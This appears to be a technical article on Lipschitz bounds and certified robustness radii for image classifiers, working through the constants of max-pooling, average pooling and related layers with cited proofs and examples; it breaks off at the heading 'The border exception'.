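# Lipschitz bounds for pooling and batch normalisation layers

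## Lipschitz constants and certified radii

The Lipschitz constant of a function measures how much the function can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 3, moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most three times that distance. The constant is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, who first wrote down an inequality of this kind in 1864 while studying Fourier series, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026).

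Deep learning researchers took up Lipschitz constants because of a security problem. An attacker can often change an image classifier's answer with an adversarial example, a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice. Testing a network against known attacks doesn't guarantee that it will resist untried ones, but a bound on its Lipschitz constant covers every perturbation of a given size. The bound yields a *certified radius*, a distance around an input within which the prediction provably stays the same. The usual way to get such a bound is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers, but many calculations include only the weight layers. This treats the constants of pooling and batch normalisation, which most image networks also contain, as 1, so the certificate may be invalid if their actual constants are larger.

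### The definition

Take a function f that turns one vector into another, and write ‖v‖ for the Euclidean length of a vector v (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The global Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

Any L larger than the Lipschitz constant also satisfies the inequality, but it is only an upper bound on the constant. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, make this distinction explicitly and warn that other authors call every valid L "a Lipschitz constant", a looser usage that is common enough to cause confusion.

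A local Lipschitz constant has to satisfy the Lipschitz inequality only between one fixed input x₀ and a set of permitted inputs around it. For example, ReLU, the function max(0, y) that most image networks apply to every number between two weight layers, has a global constant of 1. If y₀ = −1 and inputs up to 1 are permitted, the local constant is ½, because the output rises from 0 to 1 while the input travels a distance of 2. If only negative inputs are permitted, the local constant is 0. A local constant never exceeds the global one and can give a larger certified radius, but it has to be recalculated for every input.

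### Constants of single layers

A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of learned weights and b is a learned offset. Subtracting the outputs for two inputs x and x′ cancels b and leaves W(x − x′). The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. This is the spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖, which equals its largest singular value.

Convolution is also linear, so it has a spectral norm, which must be taken over the whole operation on the image. Reshaping the small convolution kernel into a matrix and taking the norm of that is simpler, but Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that this gives a lower bound on the true constant, so it can be too small.

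*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) gives the argument for ReLU in a form that a computer can check. ReLU preserves the distance between two positive numbers, maps two negative numbers to 0, and brings two numbers with opposite signs closer together. No coordinate difference grows, so the distance between two vectors cannot grow. Since ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged, its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1.

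ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but other activation functions can have different constants, so each has to be checked. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists ¼ for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A calculation that uses 1 for GELU therefore underestimates the Lipschitz bound by a factor of about 1.13 for each GELU layer.

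### Rules for combining layers

Let f and g have constants at most L₁ and L₂. Applying g first and f second gives a function with constant at most L₁L₂, and the proof takes two lines:

‖f(g(x)) − f(g(x′))‖ ≤ L₁ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

≤ L₁L₂ ‖x − x′‖.

Repeat the step through a whole network of linear layers W₁, …, W_K with ReLU between them, and the result is the *product bound*:

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

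Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants takes little compute and gives a bound that holds for every input, but the bound can be very loose. It assumes that every layer stretches a perturbation by its maximum factor, even when no single perturbation can be stretched that much by all of them. Suppose one linear layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. Together the two layers return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

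Networks with branches need two more rules. If the outputs of f and g are added, the triangle inequality bounds the constant of the sum by L₁ + L₂. The common case is a residual block, x + f(x), whose constant is at most 1 + L₁ because the identity has constant 1. If the outputs are concatenated, their squared changes add, so the bound is √(L₁² + L₂²). For example, concatenating n copies of a vector has constant √n, since each copy has constant 1. This √n factor also appears wherever one input value feeds several outputs.

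### From margin to radius

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let F(x) be the vector of scores, let y be the predicted class, and let L be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of F. The *margin* is the lead of the winner over its closest rival:

m(x) = F_y(x) − (largest F_j(x) with j ≠ y).

Now perturb x by some δ. The score vector moves by at most L‖δ‖, and the question is how far the lead of y over a rival j can shrink. That lead is the inner product of F with a vector that has +1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The length of this vector is √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead changes by at most √2 · L‖δ‖. As long as that is less than m(x), class y stays in front. The certified radius is therefore

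r = m(x) / (√2 · L).

This is the first of two propositions in the paper by Tsuzuku and colleagues. The factor is √2 rather than 2 because L‖δ‖ bounds the combined change in the two scores, measured in the Euclidean norm. In the worst case, the top score falls by L‖δ‖/√2 and the rival score rises by the same amount. The factor depends on the norm. Brau and colleagues give the general formula, and for the maximum norm the factor is 2 because each score can change by the full L‖δ‖.

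The second proposition is sharper, and it applies when the last layer is linear. Let w_i be the row of the last weight matrix that produces the score of class i, and let L_sub bound the constant of everything before that layer. The lead of y over j depends on the earlier layers only through the single vector w_y − w_j, so it changes by at most L_sub · ‖w_y − w_j‖ · ‖δ‖. Every rival gets its own radius and the smallest one counts:

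r = the minimum over j ≠ y of (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / (L_sub · ‖w_y − w_j‖).

This formula is never worse than the first one with L = L_sub‖W‖, where W is the last weight matrix, because ‖w_y − w_j‖ is at most √2‖W‖. It also adds almost no computation. Tobler and colleagues build their certifier on it, and so does *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

A small example network has two inputs. Its first layer doubles the first input and leaves the second unchanged, so the layer's spectral norm is 2. A ReLU follows. The last layer has rows (1, 0) for class A, (0, 1) for class B and (−1, 0) for class C, so its spectral norm is √2. For the input (2, 1), the hidden values are 4 and 1 and the scores are 4, 1 and −4, so the network predicts A with a margin of 3.

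- The first formula uses L = 2√2 and gives 3 / (√2 · 2√2) = 0.75.
- In the second formula, the rows of A and B differ by a vector of length √2, which gives 3 / (2√2) ≈ 1.06. For A and C the lead is 8 and the difference has length 2, so the radius is 8 / 4 = 2. The smaller number, 1.06, is the certificate.
- The real distance to the nearest input with a different prediction is 3/√5 ≈ 1.34. The boundary point is (0.8, 1.6), where A and B tie.

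Both certificates are sound, but both give a radius smaller than the true one, as is usual. Neither shows whether A is the right answer. As Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, and a network that is confidently wrong at x stays wrong throughout the certified ball.

### Why only an upper bound can certify

Because L is in the denominator, overestimating it gives a smaller radius that is still valid, while underestimating it can give a radius that extends past the decision boundary. In the example above, using 1 instead of 2 for the first layer changes the sharper radius to 3/√2 ≈ 2.12, and the ball of that radius contains inputs that the network assigns to class B.

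Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general, as Luo and colleagues note, so nobody has it for networks of realistic size. The easy alternative is sampling, which means evaluating the gradient at many points and keeping the largest value. The sample may miss the worst point, so the result is a lower bound. A well-known refinement called CLEVER extrapolates from the sampled gradients to the likely maximum. Its estimates are often close, but Luo and colleagues do not class them as a formal certificate.

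Sampled Lipschitz constants can give much larger radii than certified bounds do. Tsuzuku and colleagues took a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, drew 100 random perturbations around each input, and recorded the largest gradient. Radii computed from the sampled global constant were 39.9 times as large as the certified ones. The true constant lies between the two estimates, but the experiment does not show where. For a second network, they made training harder by adding √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class, where c is the radius they wanted to certify. The ratio fell to 1.42, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. Much of the looseness therefore comes from ordinary training and can be removed while keeping the bound sound.

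Tobler and colleagues show that underestimating a Lipschitz constant can lead a certifier to certify images that are not robust. They examined an existing certifier whose code miscalculated the constants of layers with small weights. They trained an ordinary, non-robust classifier of handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This barely changed the true constants, but the computed ones fell sharply. The certifier then marked 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of those images.

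Even without bugs, the standard tool for computing spectral norms can underestimate them. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose, rescales it, and measures how much W stretches it. No vector stretches by more than the spectral norm, so in exact arithmetic the estimate after finitely many steps cannot exceed the norm. Luo and colleagues describe power iteration as giving an upper-bound estimate, which is misleading for this reason. Tsuzuku and colleagues correct the underestimate by adding an error term. With 128 random starting vectors, the probability that the corrected estimate is still too small is below one in 10¹². If the matrix is small enough, a full singular value decomposition also avoids the problem.

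### Pooling, batch normalisation and the missing factor

The data inside an image network form a stack of grids called channels. A pooling layer slides a square window over each channel and outputs one number for each window position. Max-pooling outputs the largest number in the window, and average pooling outputs the mean. The *kernel size* is the side length of the window, and the *stride* is how far it moves at each step. A kernel size of 2 and a stride of 2 reduce a 28 × 28 grid to 14 × 14 without overlapping windows. If the kernel size is 3 and the stride is still 2, neighbouring windows share cells. *Padding* adds a border of cells so that windows can extend past the grid's original edge.

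Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately. It subtracts a mean μ, divides by the square root of a variance σ² plus a small constant ε (which prevents division by zero), multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned offset β:

x ↦ γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β.

During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch. After training, the network normally uses *running statistics*, which are fixed averages stored during training.

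Under the composition rule, each pooling or batch normalisation layer contributes a factor to the network's Lipschitz bound. For example, a network that applies a weight layer W₁, then batch normalisation, ReLU and max-pooling, and finally a second weight layer W₂ has a product bound with five factors. Writing only ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ sets the other three to one, which is correct for ReLU. Luo and colleagues state the bare product of spectral norms for networks that consist only of linear or convolutional layers and activations with Lipschitz constant at most one, and for those networks the bound is valid. For the pooling and batch normalisation layers, a factor of one is an assumption that needs proof. It can fail, depending on how far the pooling windows overlap and on the values of γ and σ² after training.

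## Max-pooling

The maximum of a single window changes by no more than the window's entries do, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. When the windows of a max-pooling layer overlap, one input value can change several outputs at once, which raises the layer's constant above 1. The layer's constant is √n, where n is the *overlap count*, the largest number of windows that contain the same input element. For 2 × 2 windows with stride 2 the constant is 1, and for 3 × 3 windows with stride 2 it is 2.

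### A single window

Take two versions of one window, with entries x₁, …, x_q and x′₁, …, x′_q, and suppose that the first has the larger maximum. Let j be the position of that maximum. The maximum of the second version is at least x′_j, so

max x − max x′ ≤ x_j − x′_j ≤ (largest |x_i − x′_i|) ≤ ‖x − x′‖.

Tsuzuku and colleagues prove the same inequality for the highest rival score while deriving their first formula for the certified radius. The bound is exact because, if the largest entry rises by t and nothing else changes, the input and the maximum both move by t. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 1 for a window of any size.

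### A layer of windows

If a layer's windows do not overlap, each input element affects only one output. The squared changes in the outputs then add up to at most ‖x − x′‖², so the layer has Lipschitz constant 1. Separate channels never share a window, so adding channels does not raise the constant.

With overlapping windows, some input elements enter this sum more than once. Avant and Morgansen work out the consequence by writing the layer as a matrix. Their illustration is one-dimensional, with kernel size 3, stride 2 and the input (1, 1, 4, 2, 3, 2, 1). The three windows hold (1, 1, 4), (4, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1), so the output is (4, 4, 3). For this input, the layer does the same as multiplication by

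```
0 0 1 0 0 0 0
0 0 1 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 1 0 0
```

Each row corresponds to a window and has a single 1, which selects the window's maximum. Each column corresponds to an input element, and its number of 1s is the number of windows in which that element is selected. Here, the third element is selected in two windows.

The exact constant of the layer follows in three steps.

1. *The norm of one selection matrix M.* Since every row has only one 1, no two columns have a 1 in the same row, and the columns are orthogonal. MᵀM is then a diagonal matrix whose entries are the column counts c₁, c₂, and so on. This means ‖Mv‖² = c₁v₁² + c₂v₂² + …, and the largest possible stretch is the square root of the largest count. The matrix above has norm √2.

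2. *From the matrices to the function.* M changes whenever a different element wins a window, so max-pooling is linear only in pieces. Draw a straight line from one input to another and cut it where M changes. On each piece the output moves by at most ‖M‖ times the length of the piece, with the M that applies there. Adding up the pieces shows that the whole output moves by at most the largest ‖M‖ times the length of the line. Two inputs inside the region with the largest ‖M‖, separated along the direction that this M stretches most, reach the bound. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest norm among all the selection matrices.

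3. *The largest norm.* An element that exceeds all its neighbours wins every window that contains it. The highest column count that any input can produce is then n, and

L = √n.

This is Theorem 3 of Avant and Morgansen, which gives the exact global constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove a more general upper bound for any layer made of pieces that each act on part of the input and have constant at most L₀. Such a layer is equivalent to copying each input element once for each piece that uses it, then applying the pieces to separate copies. The first step has constant at most √n and the second at most L₀, so the layer has constant at most √n · L₀. For max-pooling L₀ is 1, so the two theorems give the same number.

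Max-pooling a 5 × 5 grid with 3 × 3 windows and stride 2 illustrates the constant. There are four windows, one in each corner, and all four contain the centre element. If the centre is 1 and every other element is 0, all four outputs are 1. Raising the centre to 2 moves the input by 1 and each output by 1, so the output vector moves by √4 = 2. All these values are non-negative, so a ReLU before the pooling layer does not lower the constant.

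Other perturbations of the same grid change the output much less relative to their size. If all 25 elements rise by t, the input moves by 5t and the output by 2t, a factor of 0.4. The constant of 2 describes a change concentrated on a shared element, so a test that spreads its perturbations over the whole image can easily miss it.

The constant near a particular input can also be smaller than √n. Suppose the one-dimensional layer above has the input (1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1). The middle element of each window is the largest, and no other window contains it. It exceeds the other elements in its window by at least 2, and a perturbation δ changes the difference between two elements by at most √2 · ‖δ‖, so the same elements remain the largest as long as ‖δ‖ is below √2. Within that distance the layer has local constant 1, although its global constant is √2. Avant and Morgansen's method calculates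 local bounds for the weight layers with ReLU, but it multiplies by the global √n at every max-pooling layer. This is sound and doesn't require knowing which elements are the largest.

### Counting the overlaps

The count n depends on the kernel size, the stride and the input size. It is easiest to work out along one dimension first.

If the elements are numbered from 0, the windows start at 0, s, 2s and so on, and each covers k elements. The windows that contain the element at position i are those that start at one of the k positions from i − k + 1 to i. Windows start only at multiples of s, and k consecutive integers contain at most ⌈k/s⌉ multiples of s, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so each element lies in at most ⌈k/s⌉ windows. Avant and Morgansen reach the same number by counting the strides needed to move the window onto an entirely new set of elements.

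In two dimensions, every window that covers the element vertically can combine with every window that covers it horizontally, so the counts multiply. For a square window with the same stride in both directions,

n = ⌈k/s⌉².

A small input may not have room for that many windows. Tsuzuku and colleagues account for this with a count per dimension of

c = ⌈min(k, h − k + 1) / s⌉,

where h is the size of the input after padding. The formula looks less obvious than it is. Rounding up preserves order, so c is the smaller of ⌈k/s⌉ and ⌈(h − k + 1)/s⌉. The second of these is just the number of window positions: the first window starts at 0, the last possible start is h − k, and ⌊(h − k)/s⌋ + 1 equals ⌈(h − k + 1)/s⌉ for whole numbers. An element lies in at most ⌈k/s⌉ windows, and it cannot lie in more windows than exist.

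The size h should include the padding because padding allows more windows. A 3 × 3 window has one position on an unpadded 3 × 3 grid. Adding a border one cell wide makes the grid 5 × 5, and with stride 1 the window then has three positions in each dimension. The centre of the original grid lies in all nine windows, so the constant is 3. Using the unpadded size in the formula would give 1.

A simpler method ignores stride and input size and counts the k × k elements of the window, which gives a constant of k. For windows without gaps, this is always a valid upper bound, because an element can occupy at most k² places in a window. Tsuzuku and colleagues credit the count to the 2017 paper on Parseval networks, which are trained to keep the singular values of their weight matrices close to one. The following table compares this constant with the exact value.

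| Kernel | Stride | Padded input | Count per dimension | n | Exact constant | Constant from k × k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 2 | 28 × 28 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 × 3 | 2 | 28 × 28 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 28 × 28 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 × 7 | 1 | 8 × 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 8 × 8 | any | 8 × 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The crude count is exact when the stride is 1 and the padded input measures at least 2k − 1 in each dimension. It is least accurate when the window is as large as the input, because there is then only one window and no overlap.

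Avant and Morgansen state their formula for a dilation of one, meaning that the window has no gaps. Deep learning libraries also offer dilated pooling, where the window takes every second or third element, and the formula can then give too small a number. For example, a window of three elements with spacing 2 and stride 2 covers positions 0, 2, 4, then 2, 4, 6, then 4, 6, 8. Position 4 lies in all three windows, but ⌈3/2⌉ is only 2. For dilated layers, it is safer to count the windows directly.

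The count must also be the largest one, since an average can be too small. In a large grid with 3 × 3 windows and stride 2, a quarter of the elements lie in four windows, half in two and a quarter in one. The average is 2.25 and its square root is 1.5, less than the true constant of 2. In *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021) use such an average to normalise convolutions, where the kernel windows overlap in the same way. For a 3 × 3 convolution on a 28 × 28 grid, their formula gives about 2.93, while the largest count gives 3. They state that the result is not a strict upper bound, for instance when the high values lie in the centre of the picture, but report that it works well in practice.

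### AlexNet and VGG-16

AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep learning boom in 2012, has three max-pooling layers with 3 × 3 windows and stride 2. Each has constant 2, so together they contribute

2 · 2 · 2 = 8

to the product bound. If a calculation multiplies only the weight norms of AlexNet, its result is too small by this factor as a product bound, and the radius it yields is eight times too large. VGG-16, a deeper classifier from 2014, has five max-pooling layers with 2 × 2 windows and stride 2. Their combined factor is 1, and leaving them out changes nothing.

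The bound of 8 would be too pessimistic if the three pooling layers of AlexNet followed each other directly. Two in a row take the maximum over 7 × 7 elements with stride 4, and three take it over 15 × 15 elements with stride 8. Since ⌈15/8⌉ is 2, the merged layer has n = 4 and a constant of 2.

In the network, weight layers lie between the pooling layers, and they can undo this advantage. Suppose a perturbation of size t in a shared element raises four outputs of the first pooling layer by t. A linear layer with spectral norm 1 can contain the row (½, ½, ½, ½), which has length 1 and combines these four changes into a change of 2t in a single element. If that element is also shared, the second pooling layer turns the change into four changes of 2t, with total length 4t. Another linear layer and pooling layer can raise this to 8t. No factor below 8 is therefore valid for every choice of linear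 layers with given norms. AlexNet's actual convolutions may well allow a smaller factor, but only an analysis of their weights could show it.

### Other norms

The *p-norm* of a vector is (|v₁|^p + |v₂|^p + …)^(1/p). It is the sum of the absolute values for p = 1 and the Euclidean length for p = 2, and it approaches the largest absolute value, called the maximum norm, as p grows. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) establish the Lipschitz constant of max-pooling for every p ≥ 1, which they need for a theory of how well networks perform on new data.

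Their argument needs no matrices. In one window, the change of the maximum is at most the largest change of an element, so its p-th power is at most the sum of |x_i − x′_i|^p over the window. Add this up over all windows. Each element appears in the total at most n times, so the total is at most n times the sum over all elements. Taking the p-th root gives

‖pool(x) − pool(x′)‖_p ≤ n^(1/p) · ‖x − x′‖_p.

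Bartlett and colleagues state this as an upper bound. The example with the shared centre element shows that the bound is exact, because when n outputs each change by t, the output vector changes by n^(1/p) · t in the p-norm. For 3 × 3 windows with stride 2, the constant is 4 in the 1-norm, 2 in the Euclidean norm and 1 in the maximum norm.

Overlap does not increase the Lipschitz constant of max-pooling in the maximum norm, because this norm measures only the largest change. If four outputs each change by t, the total change is still t. The 1-norm adds the four changes, so overlap increases the constant by the full factor n. A bound for the whole network can use the pooling constant of 1 only if the constants for all other layers are also computed in the maximum norm. For a weight layer, this constant is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of its matrix, not the spectral norm. Multiplying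 spectral norms by the maximum-norm constant of pooling mixes two measures of distance, so the product is not guaranteed to be a valid bound.

Bartlett and colleagues mention "5 or 9" as typical overlap counts, citing the AlexNet paper. Neither is right for 3 × 3 windows with stride 2, where n is 4. Square windows with equal strides on a square grid always give a square number, which rules out 5, and 9 is the count for stride 1 or the crude k × k count. Both numbers are larger than 4, so a bound using either would still be sound. With 9, AlexNet's three pooling layers would contribute a factor of 27 instead of 8.

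### When the constant is one

The maximum function is 1-Lipschitz, but the definition of a pooling layer also includes the placement of the windows, so max-pooling is not 1-Lipschitz by definition, although people sometimes say it is. Avant and Morgansen remark that the effect of overlap is "sometimes overlooked in the literature", without naming anyone. The mistake is easy to make because the proof for one window is short and correct but doesn't show that extending it to a whole layer requires another condition.

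In the Euclidean norm, a max-pooling layer without dilation has constant 1 exactly when the count per dimension is 1 both vertically and horizontally. In each dimension this requires one of two things:

- the stride is at least as large as the kernel, so that neighbouring windows share no element;
- the padded input has room for only one window position, as in global max-pooling, which reduces a whole channel to its largest value.

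If pooling windows overlap in some dimension, the global Lipschitz constant is at least √2. For example, a 3 × 3 max-pooling layer has constant 1 with stride 3 and constant 2 with stride 2. Changing the stride does not change any weights, so inspecting the weight matrices cannot reveal the increase.

The condition matters most for networks whose overall Lipschitz constant is supposed to be 1. Serrurier and colleagues describe the simplest way to build such a network, which is to impose the constant on every layer. An overlapping max-pooling layer breaks this construction unless something compensates for the factor √n, for example dividing the layer's output by √n.

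### Maxima built from pairs

Some methods for bounding a network handle only linear maps and simple activation functions. To fit max-pooling into this form, Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, build the maximum of a window from maxima of pairs. They start from the identity

max(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½|x₁ − x₂|,

and extend it to more elements by nesting, as in max(x₁, max(x₂, x₃)). A window with q elements needs q − 1 pairwise maxima. The resulting bound in the p-norm is

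2^((p − 1)(q − 1)/p).

Here q is the number of elements in the window, not the overlap count. In the Euclidean norm the bound becomes 2^((q − 1)/2), which is about 2.83 for a 2 × 2 window and 16 for a 3 × 3 window. The true constant of a single window is 1 in both cases, so the bound is sound but very loose.

The loss comes from bounding the two halves of the identity separately. Let the two elements change by a and b. The sum changes by a + b, which is at most √2 times the length of (a, b), and the difference changes by a − b, which is also at most √2 times that length. Half of each gives a total of √2. But the sum reaches its worst case when a = b and the difference when a = −b, and no perturbation does both. For one and the same perturbation,

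½|a + b| + ½|a − b| = max(|a|, |b|),

which is never more than the length of (a, b). The separate bounds thus waste a factor of √2 on every pair, and nesting multiplies the waste q − 1 times.

The order of the pairs also affects the bound. If the elements are compared in rounds of separate pairs, as in a knockout tournament, each round multiplies the bound by √2, however many pairs it has. Four elements need two rounds, which gives 2 instead of 2.83, and nine elements need four rounds, which gives 4 instead of 16. Pintore and Després also handle the whole window in one step by writing the maximum as half the sum of all elements plus half the difference between the largest element and the sum of the others. The sum and the difference each have constant √q in the Euclidean norm, so the bound is 2 for a 2 × 2 window and 3 for a 3 × 3 window, which is better but still more than 1.

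Pintore and Després point out that their pairwise bound is exact for p = 1, which is one of their reasons for preferring the 1-norm. However, this result applies to a single window. To build a layer of 3 × 3 windows with stride 1, they would compose two pairwise layers along the rows and two along the columns. An element belongs to two pairs in each of these layers, so each layer has constant 2 in the 1-norm and the product is 16, whereas the exact constant is n = 9. The pairwise bound is worst in the maximum norm, where it gives 2^(q − 1), or 256 for a 3 × 3 window, although the true constant is 1 whatever the overlap.

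The construction can still be useful despite these numbers. It expresses max-pooling through fixed matrices and signs, so Pintore and Després can multiply the matrices of neighbouring layers together before taking norms, which can recover some of the tightness lost in the product bound. There is no reason to use it in a plain product bound, since √n is exact and can be computed from just the kernel size, the stride and the padded input size.

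## Average pooling

The Lipschitz constant of average pooling is 1/k for k × k windows that do not overlap. For overlapping windows it is at most √n/k, where n is the largest number of windows that contain any one input. Neither value exceeds 1, so using a constant of 1 for average pooling gives a smaller certified radius than necessary but remains sound, except under one way of handling the border of the grid.

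### One matrix for every input

Average pooling multiplies each element of a k × k window by 1/k² and sums the results. The layer therefore multiplies its input by a fixed matrix A, which has one row per window and the entry 1/k² wherever that window covers an element. Max-pooling needed a different matrix for each pattern of maximal elements, but A is the same for every input, so the Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of A.

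Take one window and let its elements change by d₁, d₂, and so on up to d_q, with q = k². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(d₁ + … + d_q)² ≤ k² (d₁² + … + d_q²).

Dividing by k⁴ and taking the square root shows that the mean changes by at most ‖d‖/k. Tsuzuku and colleagues derive the same inequality from the fact that a variance is never negative. Their proof also shows that the bound is exact only when the variance is zero, meaning that all the d's are equal. For example, if every element of the window rises by t, ‖d‖ is kt and the mean rises by t.

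If the windows don't overlap, each element affects at most one mean, so the squared changes add up as they did for max-pooling and the layer's Lipschitz constant is 1/k. A perturbation reaches this constant only if it shifts all elements of a window equally. Changing a single element by t, the worst case for max-pooling, moves the mean by only t/k².

For 2 × 2 windows with stride 2, the constant is ½. Global average pooling over a 7 × 7 channel has only one window, so its constant is 1/7, or about 0.14.

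For windows without overlap, the bound ‖WA‖ ≤ ‖W‖/k is also exact when a weight layer W directly follows the pooling layer A. The rows of A are then orthogonal and have length 1/k, so AAᵀ = I/k². The squared norm of WA is the largest eigenvalue of WAAᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ/k², so ‖WA‖ = ‖W‖/k. This covers the common case of global average pooling followed by the final linear layer.

### Overlapping windows

For overlapping windows, the theorem by Tsuzuku and colleagues on layers made of pieces gives a bound straight away. Each piece has constant 1/k and an element belongs to at most n pieces, so

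‖A‖ ≤ √n / k.

Serrurier and colleagues reach the same value by treating average pooling as a convolution with a kernel whose entries are all 1/k². The kernel's Euclidean norm is 1/k, which they multiply by ⌈k/s⌉, where s is the stride. This factor is the largest overlap, whereas their normalisation of ordinary convolutions uses the average overlap, which makes it unsafe.

For 3 × 3 windows with stride 2, the bound is 2/3. The true norm is smaller and is determined by how much neighbouring windows overlap.

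1. *One dimension.* Each row of the matrix has three entries of 1/3, and neighbouring rows share one position. The matrix AAᵀ therefore has 3/9 on its diagonal, 1/9 next to the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. With m windows, its largest eigenvalue is 1/3 + (2/9) · cos(π/(m + 1)), which approaches 5/9 as m grows. The norm of A is the square root of this eigenvalue.

2. *Two dimensions.* Averaging over a square is the same as averaging along the rows and then along the columns. The two steps act on separate coordinates, so their norms multiply exactly. On a square grid, the square root from the first step is multiplied by itself, and the norm of the layer is the eigenvalue itself.

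On a 5 × 5 grid, where m = 2, the norm of average pooling is 4/9, while max-pooling with the same four windows has Lipschitz constant 2. The norm of average pooling is about 0.550 on a 27 × 27 grid and is below 5/9 ≈ 0.556 on every grid.

The bound of 2/3 cannot be reached because it combines two worst cases that exclude each other. A perturbation gets the full 1/k from every window only if it shifts all elements equally, but it gets the full √n only if it is confined to the elements that lie in four windows, and these elements make up a quarter of a large grid. The best perturbation moves elements in four windows by 4, those in two windows by 2 and those in one window by 1. Each mean then changes by 25/9, and away from the border the length of the output change is 5/9 that of the perturbation. Shifting the whole grid equally gives a ratio of only about ½.

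The same reasoning works for other windows. In one dimension, two windows that are j strides apart share k − js elements, as long as this is positive. No eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix without negative entries exceeds the largest row sum, so the norm in two dimensions is at most

(k + 2(k − s) + 2(k − 2s) + …) / k²,

where the sum stops before the terms become negative. The norm approaches this value on large grids.

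| Kernel | Stride | Bound √n/k | Norm on large grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 × 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 × 5 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 5 × 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.28 |

The two columns are equal when the stride divides the kernel size. Every element away from the border is then in the same number of windows, so shifting every element by the same amount attains both worst cases.

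### Other norms

In the maximum norm, the Lipschitz constant of average pooling is 1 for every kernel size and stride. A mean cannot change by more than the largest change among its elements, and it changes by exactly that much when all elements change by the same amount. The factor 1/k appears in the Euclidean norm because the output has fewer elements than the input. Pooling a constant channel, for example, reduces the number of elements without changing their value.

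A formula for all p-norms connects the two cases. The p-th power of a mean is at most the mean of the p-th powers, so each window contributes at most 1/k² times the sum of |d_i|^p over its elements. Adding up the windows counts each element at most n times, which gives the bound

(n / k²)^(1/p).

Average pooling with 2 × 2 windows and stride 2 has a Lipschitz constant of ¼ in the 1-norm, ½ in the Euclidean norm and 1 in the maximum norm. It therefore does not tighten a certificate for the maximum norm, and using the Euclidean value of ½ in such a certificate would be an error.

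### What a constant of one costs

The overlap count n is at most k², so √n/k is at most 1. Average pooling therefore has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and this bound is nearly exact on a large grid with stride 1.

*An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks* (Roulet and Harchaoui, 2020) describes average pooling without overlap as a projection with Lipschitz constant one. That constant is exact for an operation that replaces every element with the mean of its k × k window and keeps the grid at full size. Pooling keeps each mean once instead of k² times, which divides the Euclidean norm of the output by k and lowers the constant to 1/k. The paper's own lemma on convolutions also gives 1/k when applied to the averaging kernel. The error is harmless there because the analysis only requires upper bounds on how fast a network can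 vary during training.

Two layers of 2 × 2 average pooling with stride 2 have a combined factor of ¼, so a product bound that uses 1 for both is four times as large as necessary, and the certified radius is a quarter of what the same weights allow. For global average pooling over 7 × 7 elements, using 1 reduces the radius to a seventh. This slack can also hide a missing factor in another layer.

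In *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) avoid the loss by bounding the network through an optimisation problem with one condition per layer. The condition for average pooling contains that layer's Lipschitz constant. Because average pooling is linear, averaging each channel and then mixing the channels gives the same result as mixing them first, so the constant holds for any weighting across channels that the method uses to measure distance. For max-pooling, they have to restrict the method to weightings that keep the channels separate.

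Average pooling can also replace a layer with a larger constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues tried this in a 16-layer residual network for photographs of house numbers. The original network halved the grid's height and width with 1 × 1 convolutions of stride 2. The stride keeps one element in four, and this selection has constant 1. They replaced each of these convolutions with 2 × 2 average pooling followed by a 1 × 1 convolution without the stride, so the factor for the reduction fell to ½. The median certified radius rose from about 0.03 to more than 0.08. However, they also raised the radius required in training from 0.01 to 0.1, and accuracy fell from 96% to 86%. Because they made both changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the pooling.

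### The border exception

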